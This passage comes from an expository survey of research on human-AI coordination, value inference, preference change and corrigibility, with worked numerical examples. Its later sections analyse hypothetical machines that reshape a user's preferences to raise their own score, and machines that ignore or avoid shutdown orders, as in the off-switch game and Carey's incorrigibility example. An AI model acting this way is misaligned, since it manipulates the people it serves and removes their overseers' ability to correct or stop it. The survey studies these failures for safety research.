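The alignment view also doesn't specify which mental states people should align, or how closely. Tison and Poirier cite experiments in which partners who copied each other's words indiscriminately did worse at a joint task, while those who matched only the task's vocabulary did better. In their example of two people cooking, "it will rain tomorrow" may align the cooks' beliefs very efficiently, but a cook would say "the flour is in the pantry". On their account, the remark about flour draws both cooks' attention to something they can use. Tison and Poirier call the set of possible actions that stand out to both people a "shared field of affordances", and in their view people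 talk to keep it up to date with the task.

Neither paper reports a new experiment, and the evidence they cite doesn't settle the dispute. The infants are hard for Tison and Poirier to explain because no further task seems to be involved. They accept that alignment can become the goal of a joint activity, as in teaching, but they expect this in communities that already have established ways of communicating. Their objections are stronger as an account of what adults need to work together. Even though the couch carriers expect to make different movements, each can predict what the other will do, so they can share a model in the sense that matters for assistance.

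The CIRL game is closer to the ecological view, because its players communicate only to gain more reward. A machine that preferred alignment for its own sake could satisfy that preference by changing the person's mind, as it could under Da Costa and colleagues' definition.

### Equilibrium without agreement

Two agents can also reach a stable arrangement without having the same model. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that each minimise a free-energy score, which measures how far the future they expect is from the one they prefer. A free-energy equilibrium is, roughly, a set of policies in which no agent can improve its score by changing only its own policy. It adapts the Nash equilibrium to agents with limited rationality.

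Suppose A and B both prefer success, so each gives success a probability of 0.9 and failure 0.1. Each scores an outcome by −ln of that probability, and lower scores are better.

| Policies | Score for each agent | Score for an agent that changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both press red | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Both press blue | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Both choose at random | 1.20 | 1.20 |

All three are equilibria in this simplified version, including random choice, as in the tapping game. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, found something similar in simulated games with more than one equilibrium. Each agent minimised its own expected free energy, but this didn't necessarily minimise the group's total.

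Hyland and colleagues also allow agents to have biased or incorrect models of the world. Suppose A presses red because it wrongly believes the blue button is broken, and B presses red because it wrongly believes A likes the colour. They succeed every time, so neither has a reason to change. Each predicts the other's behaviour perfectly, but their explanations for it are different and false. The difference would show only if something changed, such as the red button breaking. A would then think they had no working button left, while B would expect A to keep pressing red. Smooth cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a person and a machine understand each other.

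### One model for a whole population

Some researchers extend convergence from pairs of agents to populations. According to Vasil and colleagues, humans inherit the expectation of being alike and learn the details from their culture. People adopt the words and customs around them, and their use makes these words and customs more regular for the next person to learn. Over many generations, a population could come to share much of its model of the world. Tison and Poirier also expect models to align during childhood and over cultural evolution, but they think repeated joint activity is enough to explain this, without an inherited preference for alignment.

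Much of this convergence is one-sided, because children adapt to adults more than adults adapt to children. Suppose an adult expects people to greet each other with a handshake 90% of the time and a child expects it 50% of the time. After each meeting, the child closes half of the gap between them and the adult closes a twentieth. They end up sharing an expectation of about 86%, close to the adult's original 90%. By the same arithmetic, if a person adapted ten times as fast as a machine, their shared model would be mostly the machine's.

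Both accounts of the population are theoretical. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) review earlier simulations in which linked active inference agents aligned their models over time. They note that alignment sometimes fails and a population can instead split into separate communities whose members hold very firm beliefs. A stable population therefore need not have one model.

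### The group as a single agent

A group may also behave as if it had a model of its own, which is different from its members sharing one. Waade and colleagues developed a way to estimate this group-level generative model by treating the group as one agent, recording what it observes and does, and finding the model that best explains its behaviour, much as IRL finds a reward function for a person.

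The simulated groups repeatedly chose between three options. One option gave a particular outcome 80% of the time, and the others gave it 20% of the time. One agent passed the group's observations to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, which voted, and another agent turned the votes into a choice. The researchers used a parameter α, which works like β in the softmax rule, to measure how consistently the group chose the option that was best for it.

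- When the internal agents were identical and the group chose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes, the group had the same α as its members.
- When the members' α values varied, the group's α rose with their average, but less than proportionally.
- When the group always took the option with the most votes, its α rose much more steeply than its members' did, especially in large groups.
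- When members preferred different outcomes, the group's α was much lower.

The voting rule can therefore make a group much more decisive than any of its members. Suppose there are three options, and each of 100 members picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. The group will choose the best option about 60% of the time if it chooses in proportion to the votes, but almost every time if it takes the option with the most votes. Disagreement has the opposite effect, and a group of decisive members who want opposite things can look like one agent that hardly cares what it gets.

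Waade and colleagues arranged the agents by hand and gave them accurate beliefs about the three options, so the study doesn't show how a group forms or learns. It does show why an observer can't infer the members' models from the group's behaviour alone. If a person and a machine keep making inconsistent choices as a team, both may be unsure what to do, or each may be sure but disagree with the other.

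## Why two agents may fail to reach a shared model

The simulated agents that came to agree had the same map, the same list of possible goals and many rounds of practice. A person and a machine may have none of these. Any agreement they reach may also be worth little, because it holds in only one kitchen or because the machine reached it by changing what the person wanted.

### Several conventions that work equally well

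Two cooks in a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. If they choose different directions, they collide and make no soup. The table shows the reward that both receive in each round.

| | Machine goes clockwise | Machine goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Person goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

If each tosses a coin, they collide half the time and average 5. A more intelligent machine would do no better, because nothing about the kitchen favours either direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work.

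Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999) points out that coordination problems make it hard to say what a situation is worth. The ring-shaped kitchen is worth 10 per round to a pair with a convention and 5 to a pair without one. If a wide kitchen next door offers a guaranteed 6, a planner that takes coordination for granted will choose the ring-shaped kitchen even for a pair without a convention, who would do better in the wide one.

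Boutilier addresses this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. For example, the cooks could choose directions at random until they match, then keep to them, so the added state is whether they have matched yet. An unmatched pair should take the safe 6 if one round is left, but try the ring if two are left. Half of the time the cooks match at once and earn 20 over the two rounds. Otherwise they earn nothing in the first round and take the safe 6 in the second. That averages 13, compared with 12 for playing safe twice. Finding a convention is therefore worth some collisions if the two will work together again, but both have to follow the same mechanism.

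Two agents who agree on a convention can still fail to coordinate if they see the situation slightly differently. In *Buridan’s ass in coordination games*, two players get 1 each if both choose X, u each if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. The obvious rule is to choose X if u is below 1 and Y otherwise. This works if both know u, but it can fail if each has only a noisy reading of it. If u is 1.02 and each reading can be off by up to 0.1, each player has a 40% chance of reading a number below 1, and they choose differently 48% of the time.

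A shared random number would help. If both players see a threshold drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5 and use it in place of 1, they choose different actions only when it falls between their two readings, which happens about 7% of the time. However, this sometimes leads both of them to choose the worse action.

### Training with copies of oneself

Programs trained by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves, have beaten experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why this method works less well for cooperation. A program that expects perfect play can only gain from an opponent's mistake, but a partner's mistake can hurt it. In their competitive example, the program expects a score of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent slips. In the cooperative example, it expects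 8 but gets 1, the worst possible result, when its partner does.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, the game that Oliveira and colleagues later adapted to study generosity. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and earn 20 points for delivering it. The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchens, with 12 to 17 usable games in each, and trained networks to copy their moves. They trained a new agent with one of these networks as its partner, and tested all the agents with a second network trained on different recordings.

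Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the imitation human. An agent that had practised with an imitation human did much better with that partner. Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than either kind trained only with other agents. It outscored both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in two.

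In one of the five kitchens, which was shaped like a ring, the self-play agents usually expected movement in only one direction during any given part of the task. People had no fixed preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues offer these observations as speculation, but the observations are consistent with the scores.

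They also considered whether the imitation human helped only because it exposed the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a population of partners had the same trouble as those trained by self-play. But they suggested training one agent on many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating.

### New partners in new kitchens

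Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practising together first. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that study it with the cooking game *Overcooked*. Nearly all vary the partner and keep the kitchen fixed. The usual method is to train a varied population of artificial partners, then train an agent to do well with all of them.

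Training an agent with partners that follow different conventions seems to help. With 25 human players in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) was the only one to beat the average score for playing with an expert human, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) instead trains with a range of partners that play imperfectly. In tests with 40 people, its agent scored better and collided with them less often per delivery.

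In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a single self-play agent on a wide range of generated kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was enough for it to cooperate effectively with people, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested it might be. Zhang and colleagues then tested the method in a simpler game, where two agents have to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. The agent did well when the goals moved, but its score fell when it had a new partner. When both the goals and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own method. So varied surroundings alone did not stop agents from forming private conventions.

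One method varies both the kitchens and the partners. It first trains several self-play agents across many kitchens. These agents develop different habits. For example, from the same position in a ring-shaped kitchen, some prefer to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The method then trains a new agent to cooperate with six of them, including early and half-trained versions. The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like next, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

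Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with 73 people in two kitchens. It scored significantly higher than five other agents, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Both kitchens were new to it, while four of the other agents had trained in them. The agent also seemed to estimate its partner's skill, which the researchers could read from its internal state more accurately as a game went on. It put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, but with a poorly trained partner it preferred a pot that needed only one more onion, which ensured at least one soup.

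This is good evidence that a machine can prepare for unfamiliar conventions without recordings of people. But the estimate covered general skill, not what a particular partner was about to do, and the agent can prepare only for the range of partners and kitchens in its training. Each agent also needed three billion training steps, while each person played with it for 200 steps.

Other recent studies change the test. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, several times longer than usual, to give agents time to adapt. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also includes teams of three, in kitchens where working alone earns few points. In most of these *Overcooked* games, everyone can see the whole kitchen and, unlike in an assistance game, already knows what earns points.

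### When both sides learn at once

Many learning methods treat the partner as a fixed part of the world. If the partner is learning too, each adjusts to behaviour that the other is about to change. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side have this problem.

Imagine that a machine hands a person a cup each morning, and on the first day it holds the cup 20 centimetres too high for her hand. If only the machine adjusts, and it corrects 90% of the gap each day, the gap shrinks to 2 centimetres and then to 0.2. If she also corrects 90%, the cup is 16 centimetres too low on the second day and 12.8 too high on the third. In general,

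new gap = (1 − a − b) × old gap

where a and b are the shares that the machine and the person correct. Two fast learners can therefore converge more slowly than one, and if both correct the whole gap, they never meet. If each corrects half, they meet on the second day.

Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* distinguishes learners that ignore the other agent from learners that estimate both the other agent's strategy and the value of each pair of actions. The first kind may conclude that clockwise is a bad direction when it went badly only because the partner was going the other way. The second kind can avoid this mistake, but its estimate of the partner's strategy comes from past behaviour and goes out of date when the partner changes.

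Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* gives algorithms that are guaranteed to reach the best possible value in polynomial time in games where all players receive the same payoff. The guarantee applies when every player runs such an algorithm, but we can't program a person to run one. When one player is a person, a simple remedy is for the machine to change its behavior slowly, or only at set times, so that she has something stable to learn.

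The machine could also model how the person learns. Carroll and colleagues treated human behaviour as fixed, but real people learned during the game. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-play agents always delivered soup by moving right and then down, even when a person was blocking the way. People noticed this and stayed out of the way. The agent that had trained with an imitation human could not learn to take advantage of such changes, because the imitation never adapted. Carroll and colleagues propose giving the agent a memory of past play or an explicit model of human learning.

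### The same soup for different reasons

Two cooks can also work well together even if they choose ingredients for different reasons, as the agents who pressed the red button did. In a kitchen with onions next to the stove and mushrooms on the far side, the person chooses by taste and values onions at 2, mushrooms at 0 and tomatoes at −2. The machine assumes she chooses by distance, so it values nearby ingredients at 2 and distant ones at 0. If both follow the softmax rule with β = 1, each takes onions 88% of the time, and they pick the same ingredient for 79% of soups.

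One day the near bin contains tomatoes instead of onions. The person now takes mushrooms 88% of the time and the machine takes tomatoes 88% of the time, so they agree on only 21% of soups. Both know what is in each bin, so outdated beliefs don't explain the disagreement.

More onion soup would not have helped the machine distinguish the two explanations, because both predict every one of her choices equally well when the soup is onion. If the machine had started with even odds, the odds would still be even after 1,000 soups. After the tomatoes arrive, her choice of a single mushroom raises the probability that she chooses by taste to 88%.

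*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that failed in a similar way. It had trained with partners who had different habits but all made onion soup. When a human partner started on tomato soup, the agent ignored this and helped make a mixture of onions and tomatoes that was worth nothing. The paper recommends training with partners who have different tastes as well as different habits, even when those tastes earn fewer points.

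Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. Agents that had each trained in a single kitchen could work there with new partners but failed in 100 newly generated kitchens.

A machine can look for hidden disagreement by choosing a test for which the competing explanations predict different actions. It could swap the onions and the mushrooms, or ask her what she would use if the onions ran out. Moving the mushrooms further away would not help, because she would probably choose onions under either explanation. Such tests can only distinguish between explanations that the machine has already considered.

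### Variables that only one agent has

Da Costa and colleagues divide a model into hidden states, parameters and structure. In the soup example, the contents of the near bin are a state, and how strongly the person dislikes tomatoes is a parameter. The structure consists of the model's variables and the causal links between them. If the machine's model has no variable for taste, fitting its parameters will not add one.

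A machine whose model has no variable for the time of day cannot learn that a person prefers coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. If she drinks one of each every day, then after ten days the machine has seen ten coffees and ten teas, and concludes that she has no preference. Another hundred days would make it more confident in that conclusion. If she tells it "no coffee after lunch", it has no way to represent that rule.

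Bayesian structure learning compares models with different variables by the probability that each gives to the data. This probability is also called the evidence, and its logarithm has two parts:

ln P(data) = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy measures how well the fitted model explains the data, and complexity measures how far the model moved from its prior to do so. An extra variable is therefore worth adding only if it improves accuracy by more than it increases complexity.

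The model without time has one unknown, the probability that she has coffee. If all values are equally likely beforehand, this model gives her exact sequence of drinks a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. A model with separate probabilities for mornings and afternoons gives it 1 in 121. The evidence therefore favours including the time of day by about 32,000 to 1 after only ten days. If she had drunk five coffees and five teas in the mornings, and the same in the afternoons, the evidence would have favoured the simpler model by about 2 to 1.

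Comparing the two models is easy, but the machine first has to identify the time of day as a possible factor. The relevant factor could as easily have been the weather, how she slept or who else was in the room. Da Costa and colleagues note that researchers in computational psychiatry already use this kind of comparison to find the model that best explains a patient's choices. They also cite AXIOM, a program that masters arcade games within 10,000 steps by learning what objects the games contain and how those objects interact.

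Neither example shows an agent inventing a missing variable in its model of another mind. Choosing between models of a patient is easier than inventing a variable, and AXIOM's models describe objects in a game. Da Costa and colleagues also mention simulations in which whole populations converge on one model, but add that this may happen only on an evolutionary timescale. That would be much too slow for a person using a new machine.

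### When the person does the moving

In the ring-shaped kitchen, people ended the collisions by giving way to the agent. This was a small inconvenience, because they changed only their route. An assistant that works with someone for years might also change what that person wants.

A simple measure of agreement can reward a machine for making a person easier to predict, and so could the definition of alignment by Da Costa and colleagues. Suppose developers score a machine by how often it correctly predicts a person's drink. If she has coffee on six days out of ten, with no pattern, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. If the machine gets her into the habit of drinking tea every day, its score rises to 100%, although it has learned nothing more about what she originally wanted.

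In 2024, Micah Carroll, who also led the *Overcooked* study, and colleagues proposed a model without CIRL's fixed reward parameter. Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe it in *Constructive Alignment* as a Markov decision process whose state includes the reward parameter. The machine's actions can therefore change the person's preferences as well as the kitchen.

An example shows what follows. A machine makes poor coffee and excellent tea. Each week, its coffee is worth 1 to a coffee drinker and its tea is worth 2 to a tea drinker, and the wrong drink is worth nothing to either. The person starts as a coffee drinker, but four weeks of tea would turn her into a tea drinker. Over a year, the total value of each policy depends on which of her preferences count:

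| What the machine serves | By her taste at the start | By her taste each week | By her taste at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Always tea | 0 | 96 | 104 |

Kanwal and Tran report that the 2024 work sorts existing methods by which preferences they prioritise. Inverse reinforcement learning prioritises the early preferences revealed in demonstrations, training on human ratings favours people's later judgements, and recommendation systems favour what engages people at the moment. A machine that counts later or current preferences can have an incentive to change the person.

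The 2024 work also proposes a cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. If the machine does nothing, the person makes her own coffee, which is worth perhaps 0.5 a week to a coffee drinker and nothing to a tea drinker. Serving coffee passes because it is better than doing nothing for a coffee drinker and no worse for a tea drinker. Serving tea fails because a coffee drinker would rather make her own coffee. But doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often recommend it in real situations.

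They reply that influencing people's preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference had been weak, and in which the wording of a question changed the answer. If so, a machine risks changing what someone wants just by asking about it. They also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The experiment supports the claim that software influences people at scale, but it doesn't show that the change lasted or affected their values.

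Kanwal and Tran want machines to improve people's well-being within limits on how they may change people. They propose five:

- The machine shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- Looking back, she should endorse what happened.
- Her preferences should stay reasonably close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as no machine or a human tutor.
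- The machine shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit alone would not stop the machine that serves tea, since by the end of the year she is a tea drinker and may be glad of the change. The third limit is meant to catch such cases. It caps the gap between her expected preferences with the machine and under the baseline, both at each step and in total. Kanwal and Tran's formula for the first cap limits the size of the gap, although they describe it as a limit on speed.

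Even a small change can exceed the second cap if it lasts. If the machine permanently shifts a preference by 0.05, the sum grows by 0.05 every week and passes a cap of 1 after 20 weeks, even if she welcomes the change. Helping a person who asks to learn to enjoy vegetables would exceed the cap in this way unless the baseline also included learning to enjoy them.

The choice of baseline determines much of what the machine may do. Kanwal and Tran accept that the absence of a machine is an unsuitable baseline for someone with an addiction, whose existing preferences may be the problem. They report no experiments and do not settle which baseline or caps to use, or how to measure a preference.

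## Errors in the machine's model of the human

Even if a person's preferences never change, her behaviour doesn't fully determine them, because several reward functions can explain the same policy. A program that only has to copy her can use any of these functions, but an assistant has to choose actions she never took, so it needs the one she actually has. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this ambiguity along with a second obstacle, which is that the machine's assumptions about how her wishes lead to actions are always partly wrong.

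### Many reward functions for one policy

Some of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found is harmless. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 goes to the kitchen for coffee. Now add three terms to her reward function: a bonus of 9 for entering the kitchen, a charge of 1 for each further step she stays, and a penalty of 10 for leaving. However long she stays, the discounted charges and penalty come to exactly 9 and cancel the bonus. No behaviour could show whether her true reward function contains these terms, but the same plans are best either way. The general form of this change, called potential shaping, is

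R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state (here, 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere).

Another kind of ambiguity can do harm later, when circumstances change. Suppose a faulty drinks machine gives coffee half the time and tea half the time, and a person presses its button. She may value coffee at 4 and tea at 0, both at 2, or coffee at 0 and tea at 4. Pressing the button is worth 2 on average in all three cases, so her choice doesn't show which one is true. Once someone repairs the machine so that it gives only coffee, pressing the button is worth 4, 2 or 0, depending on her preferences.

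In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that only these two kinds of ambiguity remain if a person follows the softmax rule and the assistant knows her β, her discount factor and how the world works. The assistant will then learn a reward function that ranks all policies as hers does, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes.

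### Telling wishes from irrationality

That result assumes that the machine knows how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all her biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the policy. If she makes coffee every morning, at least three pairs explain it:

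| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: makes coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Observing more mornings won't help, because all three pairs predict coffee every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the policy she follows. The softmax rule has the same problem if β can be negative. A person with β = 1 who values coffee at 1 more than tea chooses coffee with the same probability as a person with β = −1 who values it at 1 less than tea.

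A machine that makes no assumptions about the planner can't even limit its losses very well. Suppose it has to bring coffee or tea, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake loses 2. The safest policy is to toss a coin, which can still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible one.

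When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the person does has 1,000 lines. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour also reproduce it, so together they need about 1,000 lines or more. The indifferent pair needs only that program and a line or two that sets every reward to zero. A reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, is nearly as short.

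A realistic account of a person's behaviour has to include much more than a simple one, such as which of her choices were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to separate the bias from the preference in each price. Simplicity therefore favours explanations that treat everything a person does as exactly what she wanted, or as unrelated to what she wanted. Simplicity also gives no way to distinguish a realistic reward function from its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs.

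The results about short explanations are proved, provided that the programming language can express these simple operations briefly. The claim that a realistic account is longer is a plausible conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that views of what counts as rational differ between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions.

They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward function, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption is "She usually tries to get what she wants", which excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners. People interpret one another reasonably well, so they presumably share many such assumptions. The argument therefore shows only that machines can't learn what people want from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone.

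### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

If designers have to build in assumptions, it matters how much harm a small error in them can do. To measure this, Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that is zero only when the two rank all policies identically. Plain numerical difference would be unsuitable. For example, valuing coffee at 100 and tea at 0 is numerically far from valuing them at 1 and 0, but leads to the same choices. Conversely, valuing coffee at 0.01 and tea at 0 is numerically close to valuing them at 0 and 0.01, but leads to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate then ask which errors in the model of behaviour still guarantee that the learned reward function is within a given distance of the true one, and find that very mild errors can have very large effects.

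*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a machine which assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption, while one that assumes the softmax rule tolerates many kinds. The maximum-entropy model falls between the two. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world.

A machine that assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge what a person values. Suppose instant coffee is worth 4 to someone and café coffee is worth 10, but the café is ten steps away. Her discount factor is 0.9, so café coffee is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or 3.49, from where she stands. With β = 1, she takes the instant coffee 63% of the time. The machine is given the correct value of 10 for café coffee but assumes a discount factor of 0.99, so it calculates that the distant coffee is worth 9.04. It then infers from her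 choices that instant coffee is worth 9.56 instead of 4.

One day the café opens a counter five steps away. The counter is worth 5.90 to her, so she would prefer it to instant coffee. The machine values the counter at 9.51 and brings her instant coffee.

Real people are further from the standard assumptions than this, since a large body of research suggests they don't discount by a constant factor at all. But the theorems concern what a machine can guarantee, not how often errors are large in practice. Freedman and colleagues found that most mismatched lists of options did no harm, although a few did a lot. Skalse and Abate describe experiments from 2021 in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced them. So improving the model is worthwhile even though it will never be perfect.

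### Watching people in different company

The machine in the café example could have found its mistake by watching her choose at the new distance. It predicts that she would walk to the counter 49% of the time, but she would do so 87% of the time. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) uses a similar idea, but varies a person's companions instead of the distance.

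A person who fetches coffee for a colleague may enjoy the errand, or she may care about the colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis write her total reward as her own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in the group. λ measures her altruism. It is 0 if she is selfish, 1 if she cares about others as much as herself, and negative if she wants to harm them.

Suppose the colleague gets 2 from the coffee, and the errand is worth 2 to her in total. She may be selfish (λ = 0) and get 2 from the errand itself, or she may get nothing from the errand itself and have λ = 1. If the errand is worth only 1 to her when she does it for someone who gets nothing from coffee, then her own reward must be 1, and λ must be 0.5.

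Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this works when the intrinsic rewards are unknown too. If the machine sees each person in two groups that behave differently enough, it can recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes that people follow a softmax equilibrium with a known β, know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Their practical method only requires people to be close to such an equilibrium.

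Tests of the method used randomly generated three-player games, with players drawn from four simulated agents. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in estimated altruism was 0.024 with recordings from all four possible groups of three, and 0.352 with the same number of recordings from one group.

In a second test, based on *Overcooked*, three mildly spiteful chefs worked in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build new partners with altruism levels from very hostile to very helpful. When the rewards were inferred from recordings of all three pairs, these partners behaved almost like partners that knew the chefs' true rewards. Partners built with an existing method, which learned from one pair, did not help more as their intended altruism increased, and sometimes helped less. A machine can therefore give great weight to someone's welfare and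 still harm her if it is wrong about what she values.

These results come from simulated agents that largely fitted the model. They also don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. If every reward were reversed and every agent took the options it valued least, behaviour would be the same in every group. Observing people in varied situations narrows down their rewards only if the machine assumes they are roughly rational.

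### Inferring values from other values

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to observe, so a machine can't learn what people want in them by watching how they behave. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls this the value generalisation problem. Its author, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could learn from his behaviour that he wouldn't want one. But anyone who knows he values his health can work it out.

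He proposes that machines make the same kind of inference. An outcome's value to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference she believes it makes to other things she values. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to someone, and she believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 15% to 5%. Vaccination then improves her expected outcome by 10. If the injection itself is worth −2, getting vaccinated is worth 8.

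A standard IRL program that observes a woman getting vaccinated may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding. If a new strain of flu made the vaccine useless, the program would still predict that she wants it, while a program that modelled her reason would assign it a value of −2. Such a program could also work backwards from her decision to get vaccinated, which is evidence that she doesn't want the flu.

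Knowing a person's basic values would help a machine apply what it already knows to new situations, but the machine would also need to know her beliefs. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether a machine should help him smoke. The method also relies on a rational structure that is itself a normative assumption. De Font-Reaulx supports this assumption with findings from neuroscience about how people calculate expected value, but hasn't tested the method.

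### The off switch

Errors about a person's values would matter less if she could always stop the machine. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when a machine would have a reason to let her stop it. The machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Being off has a value of 0.

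Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, a person who never makes mistakes will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

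This is more than 2 as long as ε is below 0.4. As the machine becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she errs 5% of the time | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 | never |

When the stakes are equal, the machine should wait for the person's decision if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is already certain gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person ever makes a mistake.

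The machine defers to the human because her decision to switch it off is evidence about what is good for her. If it treated that decision as a random event, it would not have this reason to defer. It may also have good grounds to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

The result therefore depends on how the machine models her mistakes. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, she would decide wrongly only about once in 22,000 times when the stakes are 10, so a machine that is 99% confident would still wait. The same machine would not wait if it assumed that she errs 5% of the time whatever the stakes.

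In the researchers' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty made it less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes this as a balance between expected performance and confidence that people will be able to shut the system down.

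### Carey's objection

A machine is "corrigible" if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that uncertainty about θ doesn't make a machine corrigible if the rest of its model is wrong.

In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action gives the person 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50, while a safe action always gives her 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty machine then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends and whatever probabilities it assigns to the values of θ. As a result, she gets −50 in 5% of all games, which lowers her average by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in any other game, so her average is negative whatever she does.

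Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing. The theorems about deference don't apply, since they require the machine's beliefs about θ to be correct, given the evidence. The person's order changes those beliefs, but the machine rates continuing above shutting down for every value of θ.

Carey then considers some repairs:

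- **Programming the machine to obey a shutdown order.** This works in the basic game and raises the person's average to 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situation in which she can give the order, the faulty version will do so.
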